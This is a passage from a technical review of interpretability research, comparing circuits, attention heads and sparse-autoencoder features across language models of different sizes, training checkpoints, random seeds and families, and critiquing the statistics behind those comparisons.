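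Pythia 1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but its features kept changing. Many of the most important features were shared between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered almost only at one of those points. At 1 billion tokens, one important feature detected the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". By 4 billion the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion it had one for prepositions. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period.

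These studies support part of the pattern in Pythia's circuits, namely that performance can stay constant while the components behind it change. They don't show that the algorithm stays the same, because neither measured how features in one layer affect those in another. A shift from word fragments to grammatical categories may even be a change of algorithm. The feature labels also rest on judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues approximated the effects of ablation with gradients.

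### Comparing models of different sizes

Tigges and colleagues found broadly the same IOI algorithm in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads. This is good evidence that an explanation can hold across model sizes on an easy task. It is less useful as a test on weaker models, because all the models except the 70M one reached about the same final performance on IOI.

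Larger models didn't always learn faster either. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M one. If the formation of name movers determines how quickly a model learns IOI, they should form later in the two largest models. Tigges and colleagues didn't search those models for circuits because it would have taken too much compute, so this prediction remains untested.

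Any such comparison is difficult because Pythia models differ in several ways at once.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Length of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
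| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 5,120 |

The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and a third as many heads. If it needs fewer heads for IOI, that may be because each head is larger. The cleanest comparisons are between 410M and 1.4B and between 2.8B and 6.9B, since the models in each pair have the same number of layers and heads and differ mainly in width. Larger Pythia models were also trained with lower learning rates, which might by itself explain why the largest models learned IOI more slowly.

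The evidence that larger models have larger circuits is limited. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Each correlation was computed from at most six models. With six, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than does.

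Larger models also have more components that a circuit could include. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated whole attention and MLP layers in six models and counted how many made up 80% of the total effect on a task about who did what to whom. The count rose from 2.3 of 4 layers in the smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the largest, but the share fell from 58% to 44%. Researchers who predict circuit size should specify whether they mean the count or the share.

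Models that can't do a task cause a different problem, called a floor effect. Faithfulness scores divide by the gap between the model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts, which is tiny in such a model. If the two scores are 0.1 and −0.1, a chance difference of 0.16 can give a meaningless circuit a faithfulness score of 80%. Circuits from the earliest checkpoints therefore provide little evidence, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

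They also left the 70M model out of their analysis of the IOI algorithm because it never learns the task. But it is the only model in the family that is clearly weaker on IOI, so if the explanation is right, at least one role or link should be missing from it. A researcher can still look for this gap by scoring every head for its role, though not by searching for a faithful circuit. The model has six layers and the IOI circuit needs only three, so a lack of depth is not an obvious reason for the failure.

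*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a model that fails the full task can still be informative if each part of the circuit is tested separately. The proposed circuit copies a label that recurs in the prompt, withholds a label when none recurs, and retrieves the label that belongs to a given class. Pythia-1.4B was at chance on the task at all six checkpoints tested, so its results gave no information about the order in which these parts form. OLMo-2 1B also never learned the full task, but separate tests found copying at the first checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, and ablating 16 duplicate-token heads removed it. Withholding appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens, and retrieval never appeared. In OLMo-2 7B, all three parts had formed by 630 billion tokens, with retrieval last.

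## Comparing circuits between model families and random seeds

Pythia models of different sizes share a training corpus, a tokenizer and most of their design, which may be why the same circuit appears in several of them. Retraining one model from new seeds shows how much of a circuit is due to chance. Comparing models from different developers shows whether an explanation still holds when the data and architecture change. For both comparisons, the researcher first has to decide what counts as the same mechanism.

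### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Two models can match in at least five ways, each of which needs its own test.

| What matches | What this would mean for IOI | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Name movers sit in the last quarter of the network | Compare the depths of heads that do the same job |
| Role | Some heads copy names, and others steer them away from the repeated name | Score each head for the role, then ablate it |
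| Development | Name movers form after a similar amount of training | Score the heads at each checkpoint |
| Algorithm | The model detects the repeated name and rejects it | Use prompts on which rival algorithms disagree, and intervene on the intermediate steps |
| Internal representations | A simple transformation turns one model's activations into the other's | Fit the transformation on some prompts and test it on others |

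Two models might both reject the repeated name, one using S-inhibition heads and the other using an MLP layer. They would then share an algorithm but not the roles of their heads. Trott argues that shared function is probably the only strict requirement, and that agreement in timing, position or connections adds confidence. As with other predictions, researchers should choose the criterion before comparing the models.

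### Retraining the same model

Trott compared heads that attend to the preceding token across nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, using ten English stories. A head's score was the average share of a token's attention that went to the token before it.

The timing of the heads' development was more consistent than their position. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the models' highest scores across all seeds and sizes. But in Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

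The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The differences between sizes are more useful for prediction. In smaller models, the heads formed slightly later, developed more gradually and reached a lower peak. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't show that the heads have the same function in every model.

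Most heads do something more complicated than look back one token. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether heads of any kind recur when only the seed changes. They trained 24 small architectures 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each. For every head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other run:

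stability = average over the other runs of the best match's similarity

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. Identical patterns score 1. If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its stability is the mean, 0.7.

In a model with eight layers, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, which are central to the IOI explanation, fall within that range, where close matches are hardest to find. Searching the retrained copies of GPT-2 small for the IOI circuit would show whether the same roles recur even when the attention patterns differ.

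The stability score does not correct for chance agreement. A head that resembles others in its own model will have a close match in almost any run, and heads in the middle layers resembled the others least. Their lower stability scores may therefore partly reflect how distinctive they are. Subtracting each head's similarity to a typical head in the other run would help to separate this effect from real differences between runs.

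The choice of optimiser also affects how stable heads are across seeds. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at each step separately from the gradient update, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and left perplexity almost unchanged. Two labs could therefore train equally good models but find that circuits carry over between seeds in only one lab's models.

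Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream with a different statistic, so the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale, but the result fits the fact that retrained models behave alike even when their heads differ. None of their models had more than 124 million parameters. *PolyPythias*, which supplied Trott's seeds, includes models of up to 410 million parameters, but it mainly analyzed task performance and how reliably probes could read linguistic features.

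### One model can have many valid circuits

Two models may appear to use different mechanisms only because circuit searches are noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, and these show how large the problem is within a single model.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common tokens and with rare ones overlapped by an average of 0.366, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Circuits found with two different samples of equally common tokens overlapped by only 0.385, so the first result is weak evidence that the model copies common and rare words differently.

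To compare what the circuits do, they started with the connections found in all five conditions (four bands of token frequency and a mixed control). They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the condition where the connections were found

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the extra connections help equally in all conditions, and a value near 0 means they are specialised to the original condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 in the original condition and by 0.733 in the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.97. The lowest value was 0.81, in Pythia-70M, which does the task poorly.

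The finding that a shared core recovers at least 99% of performance in models above 70M depends on a lenient definition of "shared", which includes any connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. Connections that appeared in all five recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Counting only these connections as shared would make the larger model look more specialised, even though its extra connections transferred better.

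To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 and had a transfer efficiency of −0.06, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 0.79. Overlap between conditions was also low in Pythia-1.4B, but transfer failed only in these six models, where the mechanisms differed.

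This transfer test can't compare two separately trained models, because a connection in Pythia has no counterpart in GPT-2 that a researcher could add or remove. Comparisons between models usually count attention heads instead, a more forgiving standard. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core, rather than only those their search had selected, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

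In their view, the different circuits all carry out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found a more serious ambiguity in their tiny XOR network, where the competing explanations described different algorithms. Besides searching for circuits, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out each one's intermediate steps. They overwrote those neurons with values from another input and made the matching change in the algorithm. A candidate passed if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output. Both passed, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

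The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one valid circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

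If two models each have thousands of valid explanations, researchers can more or less choose whether to find a pair that agrees or a pair that conflicts. A match between two published circuits is therefore weak evidence unless researchers found both using the same procedure, fixed in advance.

Language models may be less ambiguous than this. In Pythia models larger than 70M parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another frequency band. The output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. These models therefore seem to store the answer in the same form for common and rare tokens, though the experiment doesn't show how they compute it.

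### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. The method, Congruity, treats two models' internal representations as close if a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into the other's. Even two models with the same algorithm will differ somewhat, so the method uses altered copies of each model to estimate how much difference to expect.

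1. Make variants of model A and model B by changing components that don't affect the task. Each variant should still use its original's algorithm.
2. Record the activations of the models and variants on the same inputs.
3. Score 1 if A is at least as close to its own variant as it is to B, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same for B, comparing its own variant with A.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for n rounds and add up the scores to get s. Then

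congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If a model is closer to its own variant in 10 of them, then s/n = 1 and congruity is 1, because the other model is no easier to tell apart from it than its own variant is. If a model is closer to its own variant in 19 of them, then s/n = 1.9 and congruity is 0.1.

Adding the scores from the two directions can hide a difference between them. Suppose A's variants are very close to A, but B's variants are so scattered that B is always closer to A than to any of its own variants. Step 3 then always scores 1 and step 4 always scores 0, so s/n = 1 and congruity is perfect. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal this difference.

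Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two rely on counting. They built each procedure into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of it. All 600 models had at least 96% accuracy. Models with the same procedure had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting models and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so the score also reflected how closely related two procedures were.

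They then turned to IOI, for which earlier circuit studies had suggested what to expect. According to Sun and Toneva, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium was less encouraging, because some of the important heads didn't attend to the names. Tigges and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia that was consistent across sizes but different from GPT-2's.

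For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by changing components outside the published circuit, then compared activations on 200 IOI sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within GPT-2 and 0.13 between the two. A congruity of 0.92 means that the model's own variant was closer than the other model's in 54% of comparisons, and 0.13 means that it was closer in about 94%.

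The high scores within families are the more convincing part of this result. A variant is an altered copy of the same trained network, so it should have a large advantage over a model trained separately, but within each family that advantage was small.

The low score between families is harder to interpret. Pythia and GPT-2 differ in their training data and tokenizers, and their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to IOI. A good control would be a task that both families appear to solve in the same way, such as continuing repeated text. If congruity is low there too, the score reflects the model family and not the algorithm. A few pairs from different families had unusually high congruity, including Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name movers may be responsible, but they haven't tested this.

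They also conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does IOI. This goes too far, since the 160M circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads that appear in larger models. Congruity also depends on circuit discovery, because someone has to know which components are irrelevant before making the variants.

Circuits that share attention heads don't necessarily perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite another finding by Merullo and colleagues that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for answering questions about coloured objects.

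### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Every model was at least 98% accurate.

They began with activation patching. They ran each model on a question whose answer was "No", replaced one head's output with its output from the same question with the two numbers swapped, and measured how far the answer moved towards "Yes". A score of 1 would mean that the head alone restored the full difference between the two prompts. They also plotted the activations entering each layer on their first two principal components to see where the "Yes" and "No" cases first separated.

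| Model | Strongest head | Its score | Next two scores | First layer whose input separates "Yes" from "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.17 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20, 0.07 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17, 0.16 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13, 0.12 | 19 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09, 0.07 | 13 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 | 18, in part |

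In all four Qwen models, the answer became visible in the layer right after the strongest head, which suggests that this head helps create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the answer was visible before the strongest head, so the head was probably passing on or amplifying a signal from earlier layers. Someone who had studied only Qwen2.5-3B might have predicted that one or two heads would produce the answer in any model, which would have been right for the other Qwen models but wrong for Llama and Gemma.

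Bhardia and colleagues also say that no small set of heads stands out in Llama or Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head scored 2.6 times as high as its second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The case for a different mechanism in Llama therefore depends mostly on the plots. These show only two directions of variation and can miss information that accounts for little of the variance, so the Qwen models may also contain the answer earlier than the plots suggest. A linear probe trained on each layer would be a fairer test.

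The Qwen models are also less alike than they first appear. Bhardia and colleagues used path patching to measure how strongly earlier heads affect the important ones. The strongest links had effects of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The same kind of head may appear in all four models, but the evidence for a shared circuit behind it is much weaker in the last two. They didn't run path patching on Llama or Gemma because they had found no clear set of heads to trace back from.

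### Logical reasoning in Qwen, Llama and Mistral

Explanations match better across model families when they describe broad stages of processing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The problems covered 11 rules of logic and needed one or two steps of reasoning.

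They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most harm in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the final query in late layers. This order held in all four models, even when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the prompt. Information tended to collect at the token that closes each part, such as the truth value at the end of a fact.

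Chen, Yan and colleagues also describe three kinds of specialised head that recur across the models. Splitting heads mark where one part of the prompt ends, transmission heads move information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads look up the truth values of variables. However, Llama and Mistral processed the facts and the expression in earlier layers than Qwen did, and more of their computation depended on the query.

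The weaker models make this agreement less certain. Llama answered 64% of the original problems correctly and Mistral 65%, where guessing would get 50%. The analysis used only pairs in which a model correctly answered both the original problem and an altered version with the opposite answer. Llama got both right in 38% of pairs and Mistral in 35%, but independent random guesses would get both right in 25%. Many of the analysed answers from these two models could therefore have been lucky guesses.

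The shared order of stages also does not imply a shared algorithm. A model that evaluates each part of the expression in turn and a model that has memorised the truth table could both need the facts first, the expression next and the query last. To tell them apart, researchers would have to intervene on intermediate results, for example by changing the model's internal value for "¬A" and checking whether its value for C changes to match.

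### The effect of grouped-query attention

Differences between families may come from their architecture as well as their training. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

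*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took. The factual recall figures use only facts that every model in the family knew.

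| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads and so makes large models easier to interpret. But the head counts for Qwen and Pythia don't measure the same thing, because ablating one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts six heads at once, half of the heads in the layer. A fairer comparison would ablate groups of six heads in Pythia.

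The location of the ablated head is another reason for doubt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. A first-layer head that matters for two such different tasks may do general work, such as combining pieces of words, so ablating it could ruin performance on almost any task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers, which did no harm. Testing unrelated tasks with the first-layer head ablated would have been more informative.

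The counts also depend heavily on the test questions. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared set of 84 facts but only 4 on the 357 facts it could recall itself. The two families also had different prompt formats for factual recall and, as Venkatesh acknowledges, differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, yet Bhardia and colleagues found their computation for comparing numbers less localised than Qwen's, which is another reason to doubt that grouped-query attention is the main cause.

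Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change within the Qwen2.5 family. Ablating all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual recall by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4 instead. An explanation of factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B would therefore have led to a wrong prediction for the 0.5B model.

Three model sizes are too few to show whether the change is as sharp as Venkatesh suggests or happens gradually between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of ablations for the smallest model, giving one in its results table and eight in its text. The layer-by-layer results are better evidence of a difference because they don't depend on that count.

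### Circuits in larger models

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues ran an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it converts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into that answer's letter, and found a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that directly affected the output. Some of the heads seemed to track an answer's place in the list of options. This explained the heads' behavior with the usual labels A to D, but only partly explained it when the researchers used random letters instead. Venkatesh describes the outcome as mixed because the standard techniques worked at this size, but understanding of the components they found remained partial.

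Later comparisons between families have used smaller models. The largest model in the logic study by Chen, Yan and colleagues had 14 billion parameters. They report that Hong and colleagues (2024) found similar circuits for logical reasoning in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Those circuits had four kinds of head, which located the relevant rule, moved information, processed it and chose the answer. The circuits were more alike across families than those Bhardia and colleagues found for comparing numbers, but the result covers only one-step problems with a single kind of rule, "if A then B".

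## Comparing features between models

A mechanistic explanation may involve features as well as heads. For example, a model might write "are" instead of "is" because a feature for plural nouns is active. To test this explanation on a weaker model, a researcher has to find the corresponding feature in that model. If the researcher can't find it, the weaker model may lack the feature, or the search may have missed it.

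### Four ways to match features

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating activations | Run both models on the same text and pair the units that are active at the same time | A feature spread over many units, or two different features that tend to occur together |
| Comparing feature spaces | Pair the features of two sparse autoencoders, then check whether the paired features have similar geometry in both models | Features without a partner, and differences in what paired features do |
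| Training one shared dictionary | Train a single autoencoder on the activations of both models | Differences that the joint training smooths over |
| Transferring a direction | Add or remove one model's direction in another and see whether behaviour changes | A feature that exists in both models but points in different directions |

Crosscoders are shared dictionaries, so they need no matching step. But *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) points out that joint training aligns the models' concepts by construction, so some of the agreement between them may come from the method.

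Only transferring a direction from one model to the other tests what a feature does. This is easiest between two fine-tuned copies of the same model, where a direction probably still represents much the same thing. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the researcher first has to fit a transformation between them. A poor fit can make the transfer fail even if both models have the feature.

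### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching MLP neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again:

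excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

If the two correlations average 0.8 and 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

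The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, and one responded to medical text. A neuron with a close match in one seed usually had one in the other seeds too. The models could still have many features in common despite the low share of universal neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and two models can spread the same feature over different sets of neurons.

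*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The first checkpoint was a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when most of these neurons formed.

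Nandan and colleagues also set the output of all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. That is hard to believe, since the non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the model's MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small can't do IOI with only its first MLP layer. There may be a mistake in the code or in the description of the control.

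A matched control would also need neurons with weights of similar size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, and removing neurons with large weights might do more damage whether or not other models share them.

### Comparing autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of features spread over many neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare models of different sizes and generations, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

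1. Run both models on the same text and pair each feature in one with the most strongly correlated feature in the other.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features have the same partner.
3. Compare the geometry of the remaining features, using the direction that each one adds to the activations.
4. Shuffle the pairs at random and repeat step 3 to get a baseline.

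Step 3 used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well linear combinations of one model's features correlate with linear combinations of the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between all pairs of features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. If "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from "anger" in both models, RSA gives a high score even if the feature directions differ between the models.

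For a middle layer of each Gemma-2 model, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Features for related words were also similar between models. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but this difference was not statistically significant.

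These scores cover only the pairs kept in step 2, typically about 20%. Requiring a common top word favours features tied to particular words, which are probably the easiest to match. The results are good evidence that the models arrange some features similarly, but they provide little evidence about the other 80%. They also don't show that paired features have the same effect on behaviour.

### Different seeds find different features

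The unmatched features are hard to interpret because two autoencoders trained on the same model also learn features that don't match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in random seed. Each autoencoder feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which give the direction it adds. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both sets of weights matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

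Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who found that feature in one model but not in another could easily mistake a difference between autoencoders for a difference between models.

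Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

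Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though both removals eliminated roughly the same total number of activations. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to fragments of words. Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. To show how this could happen, they generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe points in a plane equally well. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also occupied much the same region of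 activation space as those from another. If a feature seems to be missing from a weaker model, researchers should therefore check whether a combination of other features serves the same function.

The number of features an autoencoder can use per token also affects stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when this number was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Such predictions could save researchers from training many autoencoders.

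The overlap between seeds also provides a baseline for comparing models. Suppose 35% of features match between a strong and a weak model, but two autoencoders trained on the strong model match on only 42%. Then

relative overlap = 0.35 / 0.42 = 0.83

Most of the mismatch would have appeared even if the two models had been identical. The autoencoders should have the same width and training in both comparisons, since a difference in either can change the result.

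### Do matched features have the same effect?

Features that point in the same direction may be active on different inputs. Li tested for this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained several autoencoders on the same layer. He then ablated a feature from one, separately ablated its closest match from another, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

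Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the autoencoder. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. When he kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder weights, every pair failed even though the matched directions were identical.

A simpler calculation predicted the result for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer. It compares what the two features add at the layer itself:

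error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. A pair is predicted to pass if its error is at most 0.25. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.95, the error is about 0.20, so the pair should pass. If ρ falls to 0.8, the error rises to 0.48.

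When the decoder similarity c is 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51, whatever the values of r and ρ. A pair needs a decoder similarity of at least 0.87 to pass. Many features that other studies count as shared may therefore not be interchangeable. However, Li's results are for image models and need to be repeated in language models.

### How features change with scale

Larger dictionaries tend to add features for rarer concepts, but they also change the features found with a smaller dictionary. A general feature may split into several specific ones. It may also remain but stop activating on some of its inputs, as when a "maths" feature does not activate on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does.

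In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on text that should activate them. They had a language model write text similar to examples that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on the new text. On average, features in wider dictionaries activated less reliably. In one dictionary with a million features, 82 of 1,347 features with clear meanings were active on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges rated most of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, so most of the failures were not due to bad examples. If a feature doesn't activate on a weaker model's inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

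Splitting may also leave a dictionary with far fewer distinct features than entries. Some features vary along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. For instance, several language models arrange the months in a circle. An autoencoder can cover a circle with 4, 8 or 24 directions, each active on one arc, and more directions give a slightly better score.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would crowd out rarer features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n entries reduces its error in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features found by a dictionary with N entries grows as

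D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large captures only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. In their experiments, autoencoders stopped dividing up some artificial manifolds early, and real features may behave the same way.

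Evidence about larger models has similar problems. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that respond to a single word and its variants. These made up 1.48% of features in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The GPT-2 figure is a count from all twelve layers divided by the size of one layer's dictionary, so the first-layer shares are easier to compare. Those were 1.35% in GPT-2 small, 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B. Larger models may represent single words differently, but three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-2 also differs from the Gemma models in its tokenizer, training data and type of autoencoder.

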